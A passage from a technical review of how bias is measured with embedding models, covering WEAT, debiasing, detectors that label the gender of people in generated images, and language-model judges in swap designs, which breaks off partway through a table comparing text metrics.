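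Newer language models give a word a different embedding in every sentence, so the evaluator also has to choose a sentence. A common solution is a template meant to be neutral, such as "This is the ___." In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) drew 20 random sets of professions, scored each set in BERT with 11 templates, and checked whether the templates agreed on which sets were more biased. If the templates were interchangeable, the correlations between their scores would be close to 1. Many were weak and some were negative, even between templates meant to be neutral. The templates agreed better when the team used the embedding of the profession instead of one for the whole sentence.

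An evaluator can therefore raise or lower a bias score by changing settings unrelated to the model's stereotypes. Schröder and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone could make a WEAT result statistically insignificant by picking certain anchor words.

### Removing the gender direction

If a stereotype lies along the gender direction, an evaluator could try to remove it before measuring anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for every word that isn't gendered by definition:

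w′ = w − (w · g) g

The vector *g* has length 1, and each corrected word w′ has a score of exactly zero along it. The correction also made the neutral words equally close to both words in dozens of gendered pairs.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that removing the gender component from word embeddings leaves much of the bias behind. Suppose each embedding had one number for gender and one for caring work, with "nurse" at (−2, 5), "nanny" at (−3, 4), "engineer" at (2, −5) and "mechanic" at (3, −4). Setting the first number to zero gives all four jobs the same gender score, but "nurse" and "nanny" are still close to each other and far from the other two.

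Gonen and Goldberg tested this on real embeddings. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their scores before debiasing, and used an algorithm to group the debiased embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested whether it could predict the original gender of 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on a second debiasing method, which concentrates gender in one number during training so that users can drop that number afterwards. Random guessing would score 50% on every test.

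| Debiasing method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the gender direction | Two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Remove the gender direction | Classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Concentrate gender in one number | Two clusters | 100% | 85.6% |
| Concentrate gender in one number | Classifier | 98.7% | 96.5% |

One explanation is that embeddings encode gender in many directions rather than a single one. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites a finding that there are hundreds.

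Schröder and colleagues reply that these results don't refute every score based on cosine similarity. The debiasing may have been incomplete, since it only covers the word pairs that the researchers chose. The clusters could also reflect something other than gender, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with gender stereotypes. This objection is fair, because Gonen and Goldberg's most male words include "rookie" and "training camp", which suggests that one cluster is partly about sport.

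However, the objection doesn't help someone who wants to use the debiased embedding as a measuring model, because a classifier can use caring work as a stand-in for women regardless of why the two are associated. A score near zero is the usual evidence that debiasing worked, but it is very weak evidence because the method sets that score to zero by construction. The score also doesn't show whether the measuring model makes more mistakes for one group than another, and it is this difference in errors that distorts a measured gap. And a model that has to recognise women in pictures needs information about gender, so removing that information could make the labels worse.

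Two bias scores can give opposite results for the same debiasing method. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied several debiasing methods to a large version of BERT. They measured the results with a sentence version of WEAT and with a score based on how readily BERT fills a blank with "he" or "she". One method greatly improved the WEAT-style score and worsened the other, while a second method did the reverse. A classifier could still find significant gender information in the debiased embeddings. None of the methods, used alone, consistently made the model fairer when the team trained it to classify biographies and online comments.

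*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) reports a similar result for language models that generate text. A small set of neurons in GPT-2 Small and a small Llama 3.2 model carried much of the information that a classifier needed to recognise stereotyped sentences, but switching those neurons off barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. Both models are tiny by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

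### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Most evaluators care about an embedding's bias score only if it predicts how a system built on the embedding will behave. Delobelle and colleagues compared several such scores with three tests of behaviour across five language models. In one test, the models predicted people's professions from their biographies, and the researchers compared the true positive rates for women and men. They report no tangible evidence that the scores relate to behaviour, and recommend testing systems on real tasks instead. They make a partial exception for a WEAT variant that uses the target word's own embedding, which correlated strongly with the biography test.

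With only five models and one score per model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But other studies have had similar results. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) found no correlation between association scores and how equally models perform for different groups of people. They also cite one earlier study that found no correlation between association scores and behaviour, and two that found weak ones.

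They argue that this is unsurprising, and use a thought experiment to explain why. Suppose people from the south of a country use "northern" as an insult. A model that classifies sentiment learns that the word is negative, which is a bias against northerners. Removing that association makes the model worse at classifying what southerners write and doesn't help northerners, who don't use the word that way. The argument is strongest for systems that analyze text written by different groups. It applies less to a chatbot that writes about those groups, because a negative association with "northern" could directly affect its output.

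Some evidence does link embedding distances to models' behaviour. *The SAME score* (2022) proposes an alternative to WEAT and reports that it relates to behaviour "to a realistic extent", given that behaviour has other causes. The direction of a stereotype may also be easier to predict than its strength. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the concepts that swayed language models' guesses about gender had matching associations in a GloVe embedding. Concepts that the person in the sentence didn't engage with still had 73% as much effect as those that they did. But the researchers had picked concepts that people already link to a gender, so the experiment doesn't show that the embedding adds any predictive power. Nor does it show that a higher score identifies a less fair model.

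Schröder and colleagues point out that some applications compare documents directly by cosine similarity. If a recruiter's search tool ranks résumés by their closeness to a job description, a greater distance for women's résumés puts them lower on the list. The evaluator can then measure the distances between actual résumés and job descriptions, without anchor words.

### Current text-embedding models

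Most of the evidence so far comes from embeddings and language models that are several generations old, but recent studies find the same kinds of association in current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The test compared 20 synthetic job postings that used assertive, "agentic" language with 20 that used caring, "communal" language. The communal postings were closer to the female anchors, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper's main experiments tested how separate chat models behave in recruitment, so it treats the WEAT results as indirect evidence about those models.

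*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) used WEAT to check a list of gender-stereotyped words and found effect sizes of 0.93 for Hindi and 0.94 for English in IndicSBERT, a multilingual embedding model. These figures don't show that IndicSBERT is less stereotyped than the other two models, because the word lists differ and WEAT effect sizes don't measure how strong a bias is.

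*Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images. For each occupation, it subtracts the average cosine similarity with female words from the average with male words, and treats any significant difference from zero as bias. This would catch a general lean towards men, which WEAT misses. But zero isn't necessarily neutral. If "man" is closer than "woman" to most words, perhaps because writers also use it to mean people in general, jobs will tend to lean male even without a stereotype about them.

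### Measuring another system's output

The same calculations can compare the outputs of a system under test. BERTScore also uses embeddings to compare texts, and some evaluations replace gender labels with image clusters based on embeddings.

In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted WEAT to image generators. To test whether a generator associates science with men, they gave it a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a child studying astronomy", and versions that replaced "child" with masculine or feminine words. They embedded all the pictures with CLIP. For each neutral picture, they subtracted its average cosine similarity to the feminine pictures from its average cosine similarity to the masculine ones. They repeated this for the arts and compared the two subjects using an effect size and a permutation test.

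This design avoids one error from the first section, where a picture of a woman doctor at (15, 9) was closer to "man" than to "woman" because of the doctor cues. T2IAT would compare that picture with pictures of male and female doctors. If the men were at (16, 8) and the women at (15, 9), its cosine would be 0.997 with the men and 1 with the women, so it would correctly be closer to the women. But the difference is only 0.003, compared with 0.04 for a picture of a woman with no doctor cues. Strong job cues can therefore shrink the score, and they may be stronger for one subject than for another.

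Wang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 associated careers with men and family with women (d = 0.64, p < 0.001). They found no significant difference for science and the arts (d = 0.19, p = 0.20). In one test, dark skin was closer to pleasant words than light skin was, the reverse of the usual human bias.

They also asked three students to look at 20 neutral pictures for each concept and choose the closer association. The students' choices had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.55 with the CLIP scores, so the two agreed on the order of just over three quarters of all pairs. They take this as support for the method. Yet the students linked 75% of the science pictures and 30% of the arts pictures to men. If each percentage represents 20 pictures, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The CLIP scores seem not to capture a difference that people could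 see, though the students may have been applying their own stereotype.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's image encoder may add bias, but they did not test how much. Their generator also uses a version of CLIP to encode its prompts. They concluded that the generator amplifies stereotypes because the association between computer programmers and men was −0.004 in the prompts and 0.019 in the pictures. However, cosines between texts and cosines between pictures can have quite different ranges, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger stereotype.

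### Whether a separate model is an independent one

One precaution is to measure bias with a different model from the one being tested, as Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) did in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mixtral for up to 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 social categories, such as nurses or immigrants. To identify the kinds of stereotype in the responses, they embedded 5,871 distinct answers with a separate model, SBERT, and grouped them into 59 clusters. They chose SBERT partly to avoid "double dipping" on one model's bias.

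The more important protection was that SBERT received only the answers, not the groups they described. It embedded "unsympathetic" in the same way whether the word came from a question about lawyers or about nurses, so it could not apply a stereotype about either. Nicolas and Caliskan also note that the clusters capture the meanings of the answers and not the link between answers and groups. Even with the group hidden, the results for one group will be less accurate if SBERT handles some words badly and those words come up more often for that group. Two of the ChatGPT clusters reflected spelling patterns, such as words beginning with "un", and nine mixed several topics, so the researchers also coded the answers with word lists that earlier studies had validated.

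Hiding the group is often impossible. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a picture shows a woman can't remove the cues to her gender. A separate model then helps only if it makes different mistakes, and there is little reason to assume it does. ChatGPT was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia, and SBERT builds on BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia. Similar gender associations appear in embeddings from Google News, from general web text and from current models by different companies. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, which suggests that switching to another company's model isn't enough either.

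Comparing several systems with each other has the same weakness. In *Relative Bias*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) embed different language models' answers to the same questions with a model called INSTRUCTOR. A system's score is its average cosine distance from the others:

deviation of a system = average over questions of (average distance between its answer and the other systems' answers)

Measuring distances between the embeddings of different systems' answers can reveal that one system avoids a political topic that the others discuss. But if all the systems share a stereotype, their answers are close together and the bias score is low. Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept this limit, since they define bias only relative to the other systems. They found strong agreement between the scores and language model judges, but note that both methods depend on the quality of the underlying models. Since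 those models may share a stereotype, the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

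## Automatic gender and race labels for generated images

In most fairness evaluations of image generators, the evaluator generates pictures from prompts that don't specify gender or race, discards the unusable ones, labels each remaining picture by group, and measures how far the group counts are from a target. A trained model usually does both the discarding and the labeling.

CLIP, the most common choice, works on the whole picture and gives it the label of the closer of two captions, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". Evaluators can also turn the comparison into a probability:

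P(man) = e^(k × s_man) / (e^(k × s_man) + e^(k × s_woman))

Here s_man and s_woman are the cosine similarities between the picture and each caption, and k is a scaling factor from CLIP's training, about 100 in the released models. If s_man is 0.25 and s_woman is 0.24, the probability is 73%, and a difference of 0.022 would raise it to 90%. Because these are the only two captions, CLIP assigns a gender even to a picture of an empty room.

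Face classifiers such as FairFace use less of the picture, because a separate program first finds the face and crops the picture to it. A network trained on labelled photographs then gives a score for each gender, age band and racial category. If the program finds no face, the image gets no label. Cropping removes most white coats and hospital corridors, but the classifier can only choose among the categories in its training labels.

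In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. An evaluator might ask BLIP-2, a model from Salesforce, whether the person looks like a male or a female. The method works for almost any attribute, but the evaluator has to turn the answers into labels and decide how to handle answers that name neither gender. The survey by Wan and colleagues cites a finding that BLIP-2 fails on complicated pictures, such as those with several people.

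### Seven detectors on the same 6,000 pictures

Lyu and colleagues tested all three approaches against human labels. They wrote 100 prompts for "a photo of one real person", using 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and ten each of activities, objects and places. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 pictures per prompt. The team agreed on labelling rules using 150 trial pictures, and two annotators then labelled the full set separately. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.86), and they discussed the pictures on which they differed. They counted a picture as unusable if they still could not agree, or if it showed no person, several people or no visible face.

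By their count, 63.5% of the pictures showed men, 24.0% showed women and 12.5% were unusable. The unusable share ranged from 7.2% for SD3 to 18.3% for SDXL. The team then computed the score described in the first section:

bias score = average over prompts of |men − women| / (men + women)

Human labels gave 0.752 for SDXL, 0.730 for SD3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike. Two of the seven detectors are CLIP variants designed to discard unclear pictures. CLIP-Prob drops a picture if it finds no face or if CLIP's probability is below 90%. CLIP-Uncertain drops pictures that are closer to a caption about an object than to one about a person, and adds a third caption for a person of uncertain gender. Face++ is an online face-analysis service. MiVOLO crops the picture to the whole person before estimating gender. The last row of the table shows a detector that the team built afterwards.

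| Detector | Clear pictures kept | Unusable pictures removed | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Error in bias score (SDXL / SD3 / Dreamlike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% / −4.0% / −4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +9.0% / +8.8% / +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +8.1% / +4.7% / +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +5.9% / +3.4% / +4.9% |
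| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | +2.1% / no labels / −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | +0.9% / −1.9% / −2.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | +1.5% / −0.5% / −5.5% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% | +0.5% / −1.2% / −0.5% |

The largest error, 26.95%, came from the detector CLIP-Prob and moved Dreamlike from least biased to second most biased. CLIP-Prob had seemed reliable because earlier research reported 98% alignment with human annotations. In the new test, 98.2% of the labels it gave to clear pictures were right, which roughly confirms the earlier figure.

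Every detector was more accurate on men than on women, although CLIP had mostly mistaken men for women in Lin and colleagues' pictures of doctors. CLIP-Uncertain was the worst, with 96% accuracy on men and 37% on women. At those rates, it would label about 80% of an evenly split set of pictures as men.

CLIP-Uncertain uses the same CLIP model as the plain version, which labelled 90% of women correctly. The most likely cause of its extra errors is therefore the change in caption wording, from "a photo of a female" to "a photo of a person who looks like a woman". Differences in which pictures the two versions kept cannot explain these errors, because plain CLIP mislabelled about 140 women in the entire set, while CLIP-Uncertain mislabelled about 670 of the women it kept.

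CLIP-Uncertain's bias scores are nevertheless off by only 5% to 14%, because the generators drew few women for it to mislabel. Its error rates would give a score of 0.93 for a prompt that yields only men, where the true score is 1, but 0.59 for a prompt that yields equal numbers of men and women, where the true score is 0. A detector can therefore look acceptable on generators that draw mostly men and still score a balanced generator as biased.

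### How discarding changes the score

Lyu and colleagues trace much of the error to which pictures a detector keeps or discards. CLIP-Prob labeled both men and women most accurately but still had the largest errors, because it kept only about three clear pictures per prompt from each generator.

The formula for the bias score probably contributed to this. It uses an absolute value, so a lean towards either gender counts as bias, and small sets of pictures often lean one way by chance. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would score 0.18 on average with 20 pictures per prompt, and 0.50 with three. CLIP-Prob does not seem to have favoured either gender overall when it discarded pictures. Its accuracy figures imply that men made up about 72% of the clear pictures it kept, compared with 73% of all clear pictures. Discarding pictures at random would have raised the score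 even if the detector made no labelling mistakes, and would have barely changed the overall share of men.

Keeping every picture causes the opposite error. Plain CLIP labelled every unusable picture, and its bias scores were 4% to 9% too low. The error was largest for SDXL, which produced the most unusable pictures. CLIP's labels are probably more evenly split for these pictures than for the rest, which would lower the overall bias score.

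BLIP-2 gave no usable answer for 36% of the clear pictures and 38% of the unusable ones, so a missing answer barely helped to identify unusable pictures.

MiVOLO's overall scores were the closest to the human-labelled ones among the original seven, partly because many of its errors happened to cancel out. The team also scored each prompt separately, from −1 for all women to 1 for all men. On that scale, MiVOLO's average error was 0.16 for SDXL and 0.21 for Dreamlike, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for FairFace. The cancellation in the overall score would not help an evaluator who wanted to know about a single occupation, such as doctors.

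Some evaluators still don't discard unusable pictures. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that lets it continue when it finds no face, and reported that it had detected a face in all 8,100 of their pictures. Their generators included SDXL and SD3, for which Lyu and colleagues' annotators had judged 18.3% and 7.2% of pictures unusable. Gupta and Brown used different prompts, and one of their five templates asked for a headshot, so fewer of their pictures may have been unusable, but it is unlikely that none were.

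To repair these faults, Lyu and colleagues combined the steps that had worked best. Their detector, CLIP-Enhance, first discards any picture in which a face-detection program finds no clear face. Another program, YOLOv8, then draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box has more than half the area of the largest, the detector discards the picture because a viewer might not know who the main subject is. It crops the remaining pictures to the main person and uses CLIP to label them. The resulting bias scores differed from those based on human labels by 0.47% to 1.23%.

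Those figures may be optimistic, because the team designed the detector after studying failures on these 6,000 pictures and then tested it on the same set. The detector still labels 99% of men correctly but 92% of women, so it would measure an even split as about 53% men. That error is small for a generator that draws 80% men, but it could determine whether a nearly balanced generator is judged biased.

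### Pictures made to show a named group

Two validations from 2026 found automatic labels to be much more accurate. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) used the image generator FLUX to make portraits from prompts that named a gender and one of six racial groups, and treated the prompt as the correct label. FairFace and CLIP labelled gender correctly every time, but FairFace labelled race correctly for only 92.8% of the faces and CLIP for 84.8%. FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so the main study left out Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces.

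In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) later ran a larger check with the four remaining groups (white, Black, Asian and Indian). They used FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 with prompts such as "a group of three Black women" to generate 1,832 faces for which they knew what the prompt had requested.

| Classifier | Race, six groups | Race, four groups | Gender, larger check |
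|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.8% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 84.8% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 88.4% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

Removing the two difficult groups probably accounts for much of CLIP's improvement on race. But with only four categories, an evaluator can't tell whether a generator ever draws Hispanic or Middle Eastern people, because any in the pictures are put in another group or left out of the count. Gupta and Brown kept six categories and reported that 8.9% of their pictures showed Middle Eastern people, 6.0% Latino or Hispanic people and 0.7% Indian people. Those labels came from DeepFace, and their check of 50 pictures covered only gender, so there is little evidence that the shares for the smaller groups are accurate.

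The results for gender are also far better than those of Lyu and colleagues. FairFace recognised 88% of the women in their pictures, whereas in the larger 2026 check it got the gender wrong for only about six of the 1,832 faces. The different generators may account for some of this, but the 2026 pictures were also easier to label. A prompt for "Black women" leads the generator to include clear cues to race and gender, while a prompt for "a surgeon" can produce someone in a cap and mask. Sambandham and Schön also kept only pictures in which a face detector found the requested number of faces, which excluded most of the kinds of picture that caused trouble for CLIP and BLIP-2.

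The prompt is also a weak reference label. A generator and a classifier may have learned the same narrow stereotype of what an Indian man looks like. If so, the classifier would score well without matching what people see. This is a particular concern for CLIP, because FLUX uses a CLIP model to encode part of the prompt. The three classifiers agreed closely on both race and gender (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were all labelling the same easy pictures.

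Even when the prompt names a gender, automatic labeling may leave more pictures of one gender unclassified than the other. *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge the apparent gender of people in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Claude never chose the opposite of the requested gender, but it labeled 13% of the women and 1% of the men "unclear". If an evaluator discarded the unclear pictures, an even split would become about 53% men, even though none of the remaining labels were wrong.

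Validation on constructed pictures is therefore most useful for ruling classifiers out. If a classifier performs poorly when the prompt asks for obvious cues, as DeepFace does, it is unlikely to do better when the cues are ambiguous. A classifier that passes still needs a test on pictures from the neutral prompts that the evaluation will use.

### Clusters in place of labels

Some researchers avoid asking a model to label anyone's gender or race. The best-known example is *Stable Bias*, a 2023 paper in which Sasha Luccioni and colleagues audited generated images of about 150 occupations. Dong and Wang (2026) describe the method in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. The evaluator builds a reference set of image clusters for different genders, then assigns each generated picture to a cluster based on the distance between embeddings.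 The evaluator can then report that pictures of chief executives fall mostly into a few clusters, without labeling the person in any picture as a man.

The clusters can still inherit stereotypes because they depend on the embedding. In the two-number example from the first section, the picture of a woman doctor was closer to "man" than to "woman", so it would join a men's cluster centred on "man". Real embeddings contain many cues that could have this effect. Dong and Wang cite research in which details such as background colour predicted gender even after researchers had removed the person from the picture.

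An advantage of clusters is that an evaluator can use more than two and look at the pictures in each. But somebody has to interpret them, and Dong and Wang argue that cluster membership becomes a gender prediction once an evaluator uses it to draw conclusions about gender. *Stable Bias* also used some explicit labels, since Wan and colleagues list it among the studies that detected gender with BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2. Lyu and colleagues did not test a cluster method, so its error rate can't be compared with those of the seven detectors they tested.

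### Whether a model should predict gender at all

Critics of automatic gender labels often call the practice wrong, which can mean that it is unjust or gives bad measurements. Dong and Wang argue that these are separate questions with different answers.

They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and conclude that all gender predictions do this to some degree. A wrong label misgenders someone, and even a correct one depends on the assumption that a machine can infer gender from a face or a name. Prediction also reinforces norms about how men and women should look, and most systems have no category for anyone else.

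A prediction can be illegitimate in this sense and still help measure discrimination, because much discrimination depends on how other people perceive someone. A recruiter may react to the gender suggested by the name on a résumé, and someone may catcall a nonbinary person they take for a woman. A model that predicts perceived gender can help measure such treatment, although it can't determine how anyone identifies. Dong and Wang use the term "gender imputation" for predictions that serve only to describe a pattern across many people or to motivate structural change.

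Automatic gender labels are easier to defend for generated images than for photos of real people. The images show no real person whom a label could misgender, and the people in them have no gender beyond what viewers perceive. Labelling them still reinforces gender norms and the habit of sorting people by appearance.

Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano to explain what imputation misses. Traditional sexism targets women and femininity, while oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. Counting perceived men and women can reveal that a generator draws too few women as doctors, but not that it never draws a nonbinary doctor, because any such image would be labelled as a man or a woman, or discarded. Dong and Wang acknowledge that a model that recognises visible signs of gender nonconformity could measure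 some oppositional sexism, but they want researchers to develop other methods for it.

Dong and Wang also think rejecting all imputation would do harm. In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to detect disparities in car lending. Companies and political actors who wanted to curb the agency's powers attacked the estimates as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang therefore accept imputation when it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative can provide, and they ask evaluators to define the predicted attribute narrowly and report only aggregate results.

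One of their technical recommendations is to average a model's raw scores instead of assigning each case to a category. If CLIP gives a picture a 70% probability of showing a man, the evaluator adds 0.7 to the count of men and 0.3 to the count of women. This can reduce statistical bias if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the pictures with that score show men. A stereotype can break this condition. If CLIP gives 70% to pictures of women doctors because of their white coats, a thousand of these pictures still add 700 to the count of men.

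Another recommendation, from Dong and Wang, is that models consider clothing, make-up and hairstyle, since viewers use these to judge gender and people have more control over them than over their faces. This is harder to apply to pictures of people at work, because clothing also signals occupation. A model that treats a dress as a sign of a woman probably matches what viewers perceive, but one that treats a white coat as a sign of a man may not. CLIP can use both cues, and its label doesn't show which one it relied on.

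### Putting the gender in the prompt

An evaluator can avoid most gender labels by comparing how a generator depicts women and men instead of counting how many of each it produces. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with four image generators and 20 occupations. For example, they asked for "a realistic photograph of a woman working as" a firefighter, then repeated the prompt with "man" in place of "woman". Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed.

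The team used the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash as the measuring model. It described each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze and objects, with instructions to write "the person" and never to infer gender, race, age or competence. The researchers grouped the resulting phrases into 533 to 599 concepts per generator. They fixed this list before comparing men with women, so they could not choose concepts because those happened to differ. Gemini then answered a closed question about every concept in every picture, with 1 if it was clearly visible and 0 if it was not. For each concept, they computed

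gap = (share of women's pictures with the concept) − (share of men's pictures with the concept)

They also subtracted the gap for prompts without an occupation, to separate the effect of naming an occupation from how the generator draws women in general. In all four generators, women were less often shown performing a task and more often idle or posing, but only when the prompt named an occupation.

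Instructing Gemini not to infer gender protects against bias less than hiding the group does. Nicolas and Caliskan hid the group by giving SBERT only the words of each answer. Gemini still receives the whole picture, so a stereotype could affect whether it classifies a woman at a workbench as working or posing.

The team therefore compared Gemini's answers with other measurements. An object detector combined with estimated wrist positions agreed with Gemini on whether the person was holding something in 80.7% of pictures, with a kappa of 0.49. Gemini's answers about head tilt matched the measured head position well. Its answers about leaning over the work did not match the measured torso angle, but the team did not use that measurement as evidence because the hips were out of frame in a third of the pictures.

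They also had Claude answer the same closed questions about 800 pictures. The main gaps all had the same direction with both models, but their sizes differed considerably. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to be performing a task in Gemini's answers, and 19 points less likely in Claude's. These figures support only the direction of the gaps, although the researchers conclude that the gaps are reliable and the absolute rates are not. Even the shared direction could reflect a stereotype common to both language models. The object detector is better evidence, because it works from the positions of objects and wrists, and its results put the gaps across occupations and generators in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.51).

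The age results have no such check. A single classifier estimated that women were younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across the four generators. The classifier could be underestimating women's ages.

This design can't show how many women a generator draws when the prompt says only "doctor". It also needs a gender label for one step, checking that the generator drew the person the prompt asked for. To get that label, Chakraborty and colleagues asked Gemini in a separate request how a typical viewer would perceive the person's gender. Gemini's answers matched CLIP's labels for 94% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the generator and method.

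## Models that score text mentioning different groups

Chakraborty and colleagues put "woman" or "man" in the prompt so that they wouldn't have to count genders afterwards. Evaluators of text often do the same with names and pronouns, then use a measuring model to score a property such as sentiment, toxicity, competence or quality. Evaluators already know from the prompt which group each text is about, so the measuring model can't put anyone in the wrong group. But it may score otherwise identical texts differently depending on which group they mention.

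### The swap design

The evaluator writes a prompt and a copy that differs only in a name, a pronoun or a word such as "female". The system under test answers both, a measuring model scores the answers, and the evaluator averages the difference in scores over many pairs.

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, used this design on 13 language models. In one pair of prompts, the models were asked to write a persuasive message about swapping lunch shifts, addressed to "my female coworker" in one prompt and "my male coworker" in the other. GPT-4o compared the two messages on 19 features of persuasive language, on a scale from −3 to 3, and judged each pair twice with the order reversed. The messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, and the messages to men more direct.

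This pattern could have two causes. The 13 models may write differently to women, or GPT-4o may rate the same sentence as warmer when a woman is receiving it. If the two effects add up, then

measured gap = gap in content + (shift for group B − shift for group A)

where a group's shift is the average amount that the measuring model adds to a score because the text mentions that group. Suppose a chatbot writes the same reference letter for Emily and Tamika, and the measuring model gives Emily's letter 8.0 out of 10 and Tamika's 7.6. The evaluator would report that the chatbot wrote a weaker letter for Tamika.

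A second swap can separate the two causes. The evaluator changes the name in a finished letter and scores both versions. Because the rest of the text is identical, a consistent difference must come from the measuring model. In a related check, Pauli and colleagues neutralised the gendered terms before scoring, and the results correlated with the originals at about 0.99. Gendered terms alone therefore probably didn't produce the pattern, although they could have made every difference larger without lowering the correlation.

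### Sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Before language model judges became common, evaluators mostly used small classifiers to score text. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes several bias scores based on these classifiers. One, counterfactual sentiment bias, uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far, on average, one group's sentiment scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. If a classifier adds 0.05 to the score of every text that mentions group B, this distance is 0.05 even when the texts are otherwise the same.

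*Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) uses sentiment and toxicity classifiers in a typical way. It generated 13,300 texts per language model and called a model biased if mean sentiment and toxicity differed between comparable groups. That conclusion is only justified if the classifiers score text about each group by the same standard, and there was already evidence that many didn't.

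*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, reports that the toxicity classifier Perspective API had an AUC of 0.97, meaning it scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one 97% of the time. The same paper notes that toxicity classifiers can give higher scores to harmless mentions of some identity groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that they also give higher scores, on average, to text in some dialects. Like high agreement, a high AUC can hide such errors, especially if few of the test texts mention the affected groups.

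Sentiment is also an imperfect measure of prejudice. Gopher often used words such as "flee" and "escape" when it described Syria, and *Scaling Language Models* points out that forcing equal sentiment for all countries might erase historical and political context. The "regard" classifier is meant to measure attitudes towards a group instead of general positivity. According to *BOLD* (2021), it is a BERT model trained on human-labelled sentences that GPT-2 had generated about a few groups. *BOLD* therefore used it only for women and men, and for European and African Americans. Regard is closer to prejudice than sentiment is, but the classifier that scores it may have learned stereotypes about those groups.

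### BERTScore and word overlap

Another family of metrics compares a system's text with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. Older metrics such as BLEU and METEOR mainly count matching words or phrases. BERTScore compares embeddings, so it can also give credit for synonyms. It embeds every token (a word or part of a word) in both texts and matches each token in the system's text with the most similar token in the reference. The average cosine similarity of these matches is the precision. Matching in the other direction gives the recall, and the final score combines them:

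F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", and a system replaces the second "the nurse" with "she" or "he". If the pronouns had the two-number embeddings for "woman" and "man" from the first section, the similarity to "nurse" would be 0.97 for "she" and 0.86 for "he". If the other eight words matched perfectly, precision would be 0.997 for "she" and 0.985 for "he", even though the reference doesn't state the nurse's gender.

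Before language model judges took over much of this work, *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested existing metrics on 943 sentence pairs covering race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. In each pair, one sentence fitted a stereotype and the other contradicted it, and both had the same neutral reference. The researchers rescaled each metric so that its scores on the dataset ran from 0 to 100, then averaged the absolute difference between the two scores in each pair. In an example about a nurse, BERTScore gave 72.5 to the sentence with "she" and 53.4 to the one with "he".

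The table shows two word-overlap metrics followed by four that use language models. MoverScore matches embeddings much as BERTScore does, BLEURT was trained on human ratings, and BARTScore uses the probability of one text given the other. The last column keeps the direction of each difference, so preferences for and against the stereotype cancel out.

| Metric | Average, six attributes | Race | Gender | Gender, with direction |
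|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| METEOR | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
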